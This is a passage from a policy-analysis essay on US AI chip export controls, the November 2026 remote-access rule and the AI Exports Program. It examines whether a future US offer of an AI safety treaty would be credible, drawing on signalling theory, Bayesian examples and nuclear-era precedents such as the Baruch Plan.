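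By July 2026 Commerce had received 78 applications, three times as many as it had expected. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) quotes a Commerce official, David Fogel, calling the contest "a race America has to win". Officials worried that they had too few staff to carry out the work. On November 16, EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration planned to name more than two dozen participating firms. The Program had apparently not produced a finished data centre by then, nearly sixteen months after the order.

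The Program may have little effect even when the winners start selling. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the government could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway, and want it to use the Program as an instrument of economic statecraft instead. That might make the Program more useful to Washington, but it would also give a neutral government more reason to see an offer of chips as an invitation to side with the United States.

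### From the 2022 controls to H200s for China

The present controls began on October 7, 2022, with a rule on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The controls were aimed mainly at China. A year later, BIS tightened the performance limits and extended some restrictions to other countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because Chinese companies had been obtaining chips through third countries. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) interpreted the bureau's primary concern as continued American leadership in AI.

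The 2023 rules also required a licence for any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reported that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still covered foreign subsidiaries.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted every country into tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips without limit, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That was enough for about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, at 15,832 units each. A government could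 get up to twice as much by making security commitments to Washington.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists Germany, Japan and Taiwan among the favoured allies. The list leaves out Singapore, Brazil and NATO members such as Poland and Portugal. The scheme ranked countries, but it also let a company from a middle-tier country apply for approval to build data centres in specified places, so a foreign operator could earn trust through its own security.

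Companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but did not publish one for eighteen months.

Meanwhile the Trump administration loosened its limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it had blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier limits. It lifted the block in July, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. In December he announced that China could also buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance by the BIS measure, and that the government's share would be 25 percent. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, including H200s, which would have to enter for testing before going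 to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into regulation on January 15, replacing the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register mostly protect American supply. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers, and making them may not use up factory capacity that American customers need. The Chinese buyer must also screen its customers to avoid giving remote access to anyone on a US blacklist.

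Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained these sales to CNBC in July 2025, saying the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". The sales are hard to explain if Washington simply wants to hold China back, but on his account both selling chips and refusing to sell them can serve dominance.

That explanation would fit any decision, so it does not explain much. The conditions of sale are a better test of motive. Washington relaxed its controls in return for a share of the revenue and a cap on volume, and it did not ask Chinese developers to accept safety testing. Those terms fit a commercial motive at least as well as a strategic one, but they do not fit a safety motive.

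Washington has treated the newest American chips differently from older ones, but not consistently. In November 2025, Trump told CBS that no other country would get the most advanced chips. Later that month, his Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation.

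### The rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, the US government issued the replacement for Biden's tiers, an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on November 19. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* incorrectly says that the rule itself starts 90 days after publication.

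The rule came out of a scandal and an argument inside the government. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across South-east Asia, and Washington suspected it of helping China get around the controls. On November 12 Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and several others had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, but the decision was up to Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

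National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes three options, all narrowed by the rule, that a Chinese company had before it if the company could not buy the best chips. It could rent time on them in another country, have them smuggled in, or design its own chips and pay a foreign factory to make them.

**Renting.** A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and 21 other embargoed countries, such as Russia and Iran. The limit is equivalent to 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 of the newer B200s. BIS adds up the power across data centres that share work, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer between sites.

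The obligation continues after delivery. An operator that later takes on enough Chinese business to cross the threshold needs a licence too, even if someone else imported the chips. Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not tell a supplier, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer who rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

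BIS exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do, if the supplier reports it. This is the only case in which the use of the chips decides whether an operator may serve a Chinese customer without a licence. The distinction is sensible, since a system that recommends products is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon.

**Smuggling.** A supplier also needs a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS thinks these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exports to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and the commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting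 the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

BIS will decide applications for the five countries case by case. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS will consider US national security and foreign policy, how well each country's export controls work, and how far its officials cooperate with the agency. A buyer does not need a licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The supplier then only has to send BIS a monthly report on the chips and the parties involved.

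**Manufacturing.** Factories and packaging companies that handle advanced chips must now treat many foreign designs as restricted unless BIS has approved the designer. This affects designers outside China too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot use one of the two routes to approval and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval through the other. A Malaysian or Brazilian start-up with its own chip would have the same problem, which makes it harder for governments to reduce their dependence on American suppliers.

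The rule's stated aim is to stop certain foreign actors from using advanced computing power built on American technology "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS is concerned about faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and disruption of the global military balance. Most governments would share the first two concerns, but a country that is behind in the present military balance may well want to disrupt it.

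In the press release announcing the chip restrictions, BIS also promises to promote "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes", which is the aim of the Exports Program.

### Two data centres in Malaysia

Suppose an American company and a Malaysian company with no Chinese shareholders each plan a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. The data centres are identical, each with 2,000 H200s, the same locks and the same software for screening customers.

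| What happens | American-owned | Malaysian-owned |
|---|---|---|
| The owner orders the chips | No licence, but the supplier reports to BIS each month | The supplier needs a licence, which BIS may refuse |
| A Chinese company rents 500 chips | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| A Chinese company rents 800 chips | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A Chinese retailer rents 800 chips only to rank products | Exempt if reported | Exempt if reported |
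| An American start-up rents all 2,000 to train a risky model without safety tests | No licence needed for the training | No licence needed for the training |

Ownership makes a difference only in the first row. Once both data centres have their chips, they face the same limits on serving Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that American operators get no exemption. Washington has therefore not reserved the Chinese rental market in Malaysia for American companies.

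The first row could still determine which data centre gets built. The American company can install its chips and sign up a Malaysian hospital while the Malaysian company waits for a licence decision from a backlogged agency. If the Malaysian owner sold the company to an American parent, the licence requirement would disappear even if the chips' location and security stayed the same. The Malaysian company might also do better to buy from a consortium in the Exports Program, since approved consortia get priority for licences. There is no evidence that officials designed the two policies to work together, but a Malaysian minister would see one part of the Commerce Department make buyers wait for licences while another offered American sellers priority.

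For an AI treaty, the last row of the table matters most. The rule depends on the customer's nationality, so nobody has to ask what the start-up is training. On the figures Scher and colleagues used for their draft treaty, just under 758 H100s could perform 10^24 operations, the treaty's ceiling for a training run, in about fifteen days. A Chinese company could therefore reach that ceiling without crossing the BIS threshold, while an American company in the same building could go far beyond it. The threshold may help limit the total computing power China gets, but it is poorly suited to preventing dangerous training.

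The November rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could in principle rent chips in Virginia that it could not rent in Johor. The MIRI draft would let outsiders rent only supervised chips, but the November rule does not require anyone to supervise the chips in Virginia. Analysts quoted by The Straits Times doubt that big American cloud companies would risk serving Chinese competitors, so the gap may have little effect in practice.

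### How neutral are the rule and the Program?

A neutral rule would apply to conduct rather than to particular countries. The November rule names five countries and relies on a list of embargoed ones, although BIS justifies naming the five by citing diversion there. The exemption for recommendation systems also depends on conduct. The Exports Program is less neutral because it excludes Chinese companies and technology however safe they are.

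Both policies largely fail the requirement that a rule bind the state enforcing it. The November rule costs American companies money, because Nvidia will sell fewer chips and American data centres abroad will lose Chinese customers, but it does not limit what American developers can build. The Exports Program gives American companies public support without requiring any restraint in return.

American officials decide in both cases. Foreigners can send BIS comments on the rule only after it takes effect, and BIS need not follow them. BIS also claims wide freedom to interpret its own rules. It used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. It now maintains that its 2023 controls already applied when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, and it wants companies that broke the controls under this new reading to report themselves. It had earlier supported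 a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed, and WilmerHale questions whether it has the authority for all of the rule. Malaysian operators who had followed the old advice would have good reason to doubt that they could tell for themselves what an American rule requires.

The requirement that denial should end when the target complies is only partly met. BIS will take a country's export controls into account, so Malaysia can improve its chances by policing smugglers better. Its trade minister had already announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. But BIS has not published a standard that would get a country off the list, although it has published penalties for governments that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and further licence requirements.

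The UAE shows that a country can get better terms. In July 2026 BIS issued a rule titled "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates". Sales that involve only certain preapproved companies there need no licence, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports a presumption of approval for other sales. Malaysia gets neither benefit. The UAE had been under the controls since 2023 because of diversion, so this looks like the way out that a neutral rule should offer. But the UAE had also promised enormous investments in the United States, so an outsider cannot tell how much of its better treatment is due to better security.

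A Chinese company has no comparable way out of the restrictions. Even if it underwent every safety test that an American developer does, it would still need a licence because its headquarters are in China. BIS might grant one, but nothing in the rule makes safe conduct a reason to do so.

### Is ownership a fair stand-in for trust?

American officials reply that smuggling is real and that they have to set a limit somewhere. After Washington tightened its controls on China, four Southeast Asian countries (Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand) began to appear regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, well above where the size of their economies would suggest. One company, Megaspeed, bought billions of dollars' worth. Requiring a licence lets BIS examine a sale while it can still stop the chips from leaving.

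They can also defend the exemption for American owners. BIS cannot easily audit a private company in Johor, but it can demand records from an American parent, fine it, or refer its managers for prosecution. That gives the parent a strong reason to keep chips from leaking. On this argument, the exemption depends on ownership because American law can reach American owners, and it does not imply that Malaysians are less honest. The monthly reports provide a check on American owners too.

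The first half of this reply is strong, because the five-country requirement does have a purpose other than helping American companies, and any treaty that relied on withholding chips would need something similar. The import figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Not all of those chips were smuggled, since many went to data centres that rented them to Chinese companies, a practice BIS was not then treating as a violation. Brazil is not among those top importers. Washington could also have begun with the narrower step of blacklisting Megaspeed, which several of its own departments had wanted for months.

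The defence of ownership is weaker, because American companies smuggle chips too. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Their prosecution under American law partly supports the officials' point, but they had been shipping chips for months before they were caught.

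BIS has ways to establish trust that don't depend on ownership. It preapproves companies in the UAE. Biden's tiers let foreign operators qualify for data centre approvals through their own security measures, but the November rule abolished that route. A general scheme for trusted buyers survives, so a Malaysian company may still be able to qualify in advance, but an American company gets its exemption automatically. If reach were the only concern, BIS could offer the same exemption to any owner that accepted American audits and posted a large bond. Judging buyers by ownership is a reasonable shortcut for an agency with too few staff, but it also favours the companies that the Exports Program exists to promote, and other governments are bound to notice.

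Premise 2 therefore holds, although Washington has not followed a single plan to contain China. It sold China H200s and restricted China's access to rented ones in the same year. Its departments disagreed about Megaspeed, and Trump told reporters that there were "two different views" and that both were acceptable. The decisions all served some American advantage, whether military, commercial or diplomatic. The concern about weapons and cyberattacks is real and overlaps with a treaty's purpose, but BIS applies it according to where a company is headquartered. None of the main conditions for buying a chip, in Washington's dealings with China or in the November rule, depends on whether the buyer develops AI safely.

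BIS could quickly change part of this by opening the American exemption to any owner in the five countries that files the same reports and lets inspectors see its customer records. It is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. American companies would lose a head start over their local competitors, but that loss is small compared with the limits on training they would have to accept under a treaty.

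## When past statements make a later offer hard to believe

If a future president offers a safety treaty and promises to withhold chips only from states that break it or do not join, officials in Beijing and Brasília will have to decide whether to believe the promise. Because they cannot observe the president's motives, they will, according to premise 3, interpret the promise in light of the earlier talk of dominance and which buyers got chips. Signalling theorists have worked out fairly precisely when a government should reason this way, but scholars dispute whether governments actually do.

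### What a promise can tell a rival

Cheap talk is a statement that speakers lose nothing by making and could make whether or not they are sincere. In the formal version, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sets out briefly, the listener also cannot verify the claim.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the original model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender divides the possibilities into bands and reveals only which band the truth lies in.

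A small example with invented numbers shows why. The danger from some AI system lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and only Washington knows the level. Other governments want restrictions that match the danger. Washington wants restrictions that are 0.1 stricter, because they would also protect its lead. If it named an exact figure, it would exaggerate, and the others would expect this and discount the figure. But Washington can still credibly say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The others respond with the middle of each band, 0.15 or 0.65. At exactly 0.3, Washington would like restrictions of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below 0.3 it prefers the response to "low", and above 0.3 it prefers the response to "high", so it gains nothing by lying. If Washington wanted restrictions at least 0.25 stricter than the others do, it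 would say "high" almost regardless of the danger, and the others would learn nothing from the message.

According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, talk can reveal everything when two sides' interests match completely, but nothing useful when one side's gain is always the other's loss. The United States and China are somewhere in between, since both would suffer from a loss of control over AI but they compete over much else. Beijing therefore has some reason to believe an American warning about AI, but less reason the more it thinks Washington would gain from a treaty's restrictions. Talk of dominance makes such warnings less credible because it raises Beijing's estimate of that gain.

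Foreign governments should discount a president's boasts about AI dominance less heavily than his promises of neutrality. A promise of neutrality helps him whether or not he means it. A boast alarms governments whose help he would need if he cared about safety, but it does less harm to a president who only wants an advantage, because he was not counting on their trust. The boast is therefore some evidence that he wants an advantage. Domestic politics weakens that evidence, since a president who cares only about safety may still talk about dominance because voters like it.

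### Acts that are expensive to fake

A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to imitate. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs up front, for example by mobilizing troops, or they can tie their hands by making commitments they would be punished for breaking, usually by voters. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

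The United States could use either method to back a promise about chips. Pausing its largest training runs would sink costs, because it could not recover the lost months whatever China did next. It could tie its hands by placing a large deposit with a neutral bank, which would pay any treaty member wrongly refused chips. If the United States kept its promise, it would lose little beyond the use of the money.

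Fearon's hand-tying leader mainly wants others to believe his threats. A government that wants to withhold chips for everyone's safety has the harder task of convincing others that it will not exploit them. Two governments may both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still end up racing, because each fears being the only one to hold back. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. A reassuring signal has to be risky enough to deter an untrustworthy government, but not so risky that a trustworthy one refuses to send it. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

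Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that such signals are harder to find than this suggests. The usual ones, such as cutting forces or accepting arms control, also make honest states more vulnerable. An American pause would have the same problem. A president who sincerely wanted a treaty might refuse to pause because a third country could catch up, and Beijing would struggle to tell that refusal from bad faith.

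Tying hands, which means making a public commitment that voters would punish a leader for breaking, also works less well for reassurance than for threats. Voters who distrust a rival are unlikely to punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to it, and Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. A president's public promise to Beijing is therefore a poor substitute for a deposit that the US would lose by breaking its word.

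A state's promises are also harder to believe while its power is still growing. A rising state has reason to behave well while others can still stop it, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do later. Yoder's main example is China, but the argument applies to any state that expects AI to make it much stronger. The United States is already ahead, and if its officials are right about superintelligence, it could become far more powerful. A promise it makes before then may be a poor guide to what it does afterwards.

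Yoder's last point fits chip controls best. One act can serve several aims, and the other side cannot see which one prompted it. When American officials refuse a chip sale, they may be worried about biological weapons or the military balance, or they may want to help American cloud companies. Yoder argues that a state with hostile aims will explain an unfriendly act by whichever motive worries the other side least. For chips that motive is safety, so an insincere government would give the same explanation as one whose concern for safety was real.

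Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance, and companies may offer one way around these obstacles. According to *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, a leader with good intentions can reveal them just by announcing that he will cooperate, provided that firms under intense competition make expensive changes because they expect him to. Presumably an insincere leader would not want to put his own economy through those changes needlessly. If Nvidia and the cloud companies rewrote their investment plans on the day a president announced a treaty, the economic consequences would make his announcement more credible. The announcement would be much less credible if the companies waited to see whether he meant it.

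### A worked example

Probabilities show how these kinds of evidence combine. The numbers below are illustrative, and no one has measured them. An observer starts out 50 percent confident that the United States withholds chips for safety's sake, and the only other possibility is that it seeks an advantage. The observer then learns three things about the US government. Bayes' rule gives the change in belief:

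odds after = odds before × (chance that a safety-minded government would do this ÷ chance that an advantage-seeking one would)

| What the observer learns | Chance if safety-minded | Chance if advantage-seeking | Belief in safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It talks of dominance | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| It exempts its own firms from a chip rule | 0.2 | 0.8 | 14% |
| It accepts a costly restraint on its own firms | 0.5 | 0.05 | 63% |

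Talk of dominance multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two thirds, which lowers even odds to 2 to 3, a probability of 40 percent. The exemption divides the odds by four, and the restraint multiplies them by ten.

Conduct matters more than the slogan in this example. If the government had never talked of dominance but had done everything else the same, the observer would finish at 71 percent instead of 63. If it had kept the slogan but dropped the exemption, he would finish at 87 percent. A government that wanted to be believed and could make only one change should drop the exemption, like the one for American owners in the November 2026 rule.

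The slogan matters much more if a safety-minded government would rarely use it. The next table changes only that number.

| Chance that a safety-minded government talks of dominance | After the talk | After the exemption | After the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 3% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 14% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 20% | 71% |

In the bottom row, both kinds of government talk this way equally often, so the observer learns nothing from it. In the top row, the talk is such strong evidence that even a restraint requiring a large sacrifice leaves his estimate at 22 percent. Two officials could therefore agree about everything the United States has done and still disagree about what it wants. A Brazilian diplomat who has spent years in Washington and thinks every president has to sound like this would be near the bottom row, while a Chinese official who takes a declared national aim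 at face value would be near the top.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the pieces of evidence are independent once the motive is known. An observer who counted ten speeches about dominance as ten separate pieces of evidence would reach an estimate below 2 percent. But if one team drafted all ten from the same strategy, together they are little more evidence than a single speech. The slogan and the exemption may also come from the same officials, in which case the example overstates their combined effect.

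When a new president makes the offer, most of the old evidence is about earlier presidents, while any new restraint is evidence about the person making the offer. How much the old evidence still counts depends on whether foreign governments are judging the president's credibility or the country's.

### Who changes their mind

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that officials fit new information into the image they already have of another state. They therefore don't follow Bayes' rule closely. They also tend to see other governments as more united and deliberate than those governments are. American departments disagreed for months about blacklisting Megaspeed, but officials in Beijing could easily see the rule that followed as the next step in a plan. Jervis also observed that officials who know their own intentions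 are peaceful often assume that everyone else can see this. Americans who believe in a safety treaty may therefore offer too little reassurance.

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) tested whether existing beliefs affect how people respond to costly signals. It used two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The signals were most likely to change the beliefs of people who needed reassurance least, so they widened differences of opinion. The paper concludes that a government has to know something about its audience before it can reassure it.

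Two officials in the example above could diverge in the same way. One is 40 percent confident that Washington's motive is safety, and the other is 14 percent confident. After learning of the costly restraint, the trusting official uses the table's probabilities and becomes 87 percent confident. The suspicious one thinks an advantage-seeking government might well accept the restraint as a trick, and puts the chance of that at 0.25 instead of 0.05, so his confidence rises only to 25 percent. Both are more confident than before, but the gap between them has grown from 26 points to 62.

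Politicians seem to respond to costly signals too. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both of Fearon's methods affected how resolved they thought another state was. The members' views about foreign policy influenced how credible they found the signals more than their political or military experience did. Showing that you will fight is easier than showing that you will hold back, so this is only indirect evidence that costly signals can reassure. *Quick on the Draw* examines a negativity bias in how Americans interpret costly signals. People with such a bias give unfriendly acts more weight than friendly ones, which is another reason for caution about reassurance.

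None of these experiments involved chips or AI, and the participants were American or Israeli. The results make it likely that hawks and doves in Beijing would interpret an American pause differently, but they don't show which group would win the argument.

### Do governments judge by the record?

Some scholars doubt that a state's past behaviour affects its credibility as much as governments suppose. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that observers attribute conduct they dislike to a state's character and conduct they welcome to its circumstances. Daryl Press went further in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), arguing that leaders in a crisis judge an opponent's threats by its present power and interests and pay little attention to whether it kept its word in the past.

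If Mercer's theory is right, Beijing would take a US refusal to sell chips as proof of what America is like, but would attribute the sale of H200s to lobbying by Nvidia. The United States would then get little credit for doing things Beijing wants, even though its refusals would still count against it.

Press's theory is the main challenge to premise 3, because it implies that the old speeches should hardly matter. But it would not make the promise believable either, because foreign officials would ask what the United States could gain by withholding chips and whether anyone could stop it. The answers might worry them more than the speeches did.

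Mercer and Press were mainly concerned with threats. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) applied the dispute to promises of restraint. A demand backed by a threat works only if the target also believes that giving in will spare it punishment. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes the threat more believable and the assurance less so, because a strong state can easily come back with another demand. A strong state therefore needs a reputation for leaving others alone once they have complied.

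The researchers tested this on 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Each participant played an adviser in an imaginary crisis set in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognize its claim to islands that Japan administers. Some participants read that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands, and the rest read that it had pressed Vietnam for more. They also varied whether China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region.

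Participants were more confident that China would leave American forces alone after a concession if they read that it had kept its deal with Vietnam (an average of 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4) than if they read that it had pressed Vietnam for more (1.72). Those who read that it had kept the deal were also about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand, and they found China's threat no less believable. Chinese military superiority lowered confidence in the assurance by about 0.2 points and raised belief in the threat by about twice as much.

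These effects are modest. China's record with Vietnam accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in confidence. But participants read about just one past episode, while Chinese officials have four years of American chip policy to study. The participants were ordinary citizens, though Cebul and colleagues expect officials to think harder about an opponent's next move. The experiment supports a limited form of premise 3, that people use a state's conduct towards one country to predict its conduct towards another, but it did not test whether they also use slogans to make such predictions.

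### Motive and commitment

The argument in five premises conflates the belief that Washington is withholding chips for safety reasons with the belief that it will restore supply when the target complies. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, similarly distinguishes a government that hides its intentions from one that cannot bind itself to keep a bargain. Even if everyone knew what the second government wanted now, they could still fear what it would do later.

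A safety-minded government might refuse to restore supply because it sincerely worries that the target would cheat again once it had enough chips. A government that wants an advantage might restore supply promptly for the revenue, which seems to have been part of the reason for selling H200s to China.

Different evidence also bears on each of the two beliefs. Talk of dominance mainly concerns motive, while a government worried about commitment would look at how long American rules last. Washington has reversed itself on H20 sales, Biden's country tiers and rented computing power. Those reversals would give a Malaysian minister reason to doubt a promise of steady supply even if the minister had never heard an American speech about AI.

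In another invented example, a country has lost its supply of chips, and Washington offers to restore it if the country complies with a treaty. The chips are worth 100 to the country, and compliance costs 50. If it refuses, it still has a 10 percent chance of getting chips some other way, so refusing is worth 10 on average. It should comply only if it thinks Washington is more than 60 percent likely to restore supply.

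Like the observer before the costly restraint, the country sees a 14 percent chance that Washington's motive is safety. It expects a safety-minded government to restore supply 90 percent of the time and an advantage-seeking one 40 percent of the time. This puts the overall chance of restored supply at 47 percent, so the country refuses. A costly restraint would raise its belief in the safety motive to 63 percent and the chance of supply to 71 percent, which is enough for it to accept.

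The chance of supply could also pass 60 percent if a treaty penalized breaking the promise so heavily that even an advantage-seeking government would restore supply 80 percent of the time. The chance would then rise to 81 percent, and the country should comply even while believing that Washington is almost certainly seeking its own advantage. For a buyer that mainly wants chips, a reliable penalty may therefore matter more than a change in Washington's motives. The penalty would also be more likely to survive a change of president, provided that the president could not cancel it alone.

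### Could a treaty work without trust?

The most serious objection to premise 3 is that states often make agreements with rivals they distrust. They need some common interest and a way to catch cheating, but they do not need to believe that the other side means well. If inspectors can count the chips in every large data centre, past statements about dominance may not matter.

The objection is right that a treaty could verify the enforcer's obligations along with everyone else's, since countries can count chip deliveries as well as training runs. But inspection reduces the need for trust without always removing it. Kydd's problem of mutual restraint illustrates this with invented payoffs. China values mutual restraint at 1 and a mutual race at 0. If it holds back while the United States races, it loses 2, and if it races while the United States holds back, it gains 0.5. China also assumes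 that a trustworthy United States would hold back and an untrustworthy one would race. China should then hold back only if it is more than 80 percent confident that the United States is trustworthy.

If inspectors catch cheating early enough that China loses only 0.25 by being the only side to hold back, the confidence China needs falls from 80 percent to 33 percent. In the earlier example, the observer's confidence was 14 percent after the dominance talk and the exemption, and 63 percent after the restraint. China would therefore need both inspection and the restraint, because 14 percent is too low even with inspection and 63 percent is enough only with it. Inspection could be enough by itself with other numbers, especially if China had less to lose or cheating were unprofitable for the United States.

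Premise 3 therefore matters most where a treaty leaves its enforcers to use their judgement. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but someone has to decide whether an ambiguous training record amounts to a violation. Someone also has to lower the limit on training as algorithms improve, and an American official who proposed a lower limit just as a Chinese company approached the old one would revive suspicions about American motives. China could also verify that a location check on a chip works as described and still not know whether American intelligence agencies would use the results to choose targets. A treaty with fixed limits and automatic restoration of supply would rely less on good faith, but it would also be slower to adapt to unexpected changes in the technology.

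## Earlier arms agreements proposed by states seeking supremacy

According to premise 3, governments judge a new measure by what its sponsor has already said and done. Survey experiments can test how individuals reason, but a government facing a real treaty also has to consider armies, budgets and allies. Nuclear history includes four cases in which a state asked others for restraint while trying to stay ahead itself. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 all took effect, a better record than premise 3 would suggest.

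### The Baruch Plan

When the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. American leaders spoke of holding the bomb as a "sacred trust". On June 14 the financier Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had chosen largely because Congress trusted him, presented the American plan to the commission's twelve members.

In his speech, Baruch offered to give up the bomb altogether (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). An international authority would own or manage all nuclear work that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, and it would spread its plants around the world. Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that nobody proposed anything so radical for other weapons in the 1940s.

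The steps would have come in roughly this order:

1. Governments agree on a charter for the authority, with punishments for violators.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and begins to take control of them.
3. It takes over dangerous plants in stages.
4. Once the system is working, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over its remaining knowledge.

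Baruch gave no dates. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for Congress, the memoranda in which his delegation explained the plan gave none either.

The uranium survey would have covered every country, but Washington would have learned far more from it than Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe call the sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then walked away, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that under the plan it would have to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Truman made Wallace resign after he went public with his criticism.

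The United States had a respectable reason for disarming last. It had sent most of its soldiers home after the war, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser who helped shape the policy, argued that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. But disarming last suited both a sincere but nervous government and one that wanted to keep its nuclear monopoly, and the Soviets could not tell which they were dealing with.

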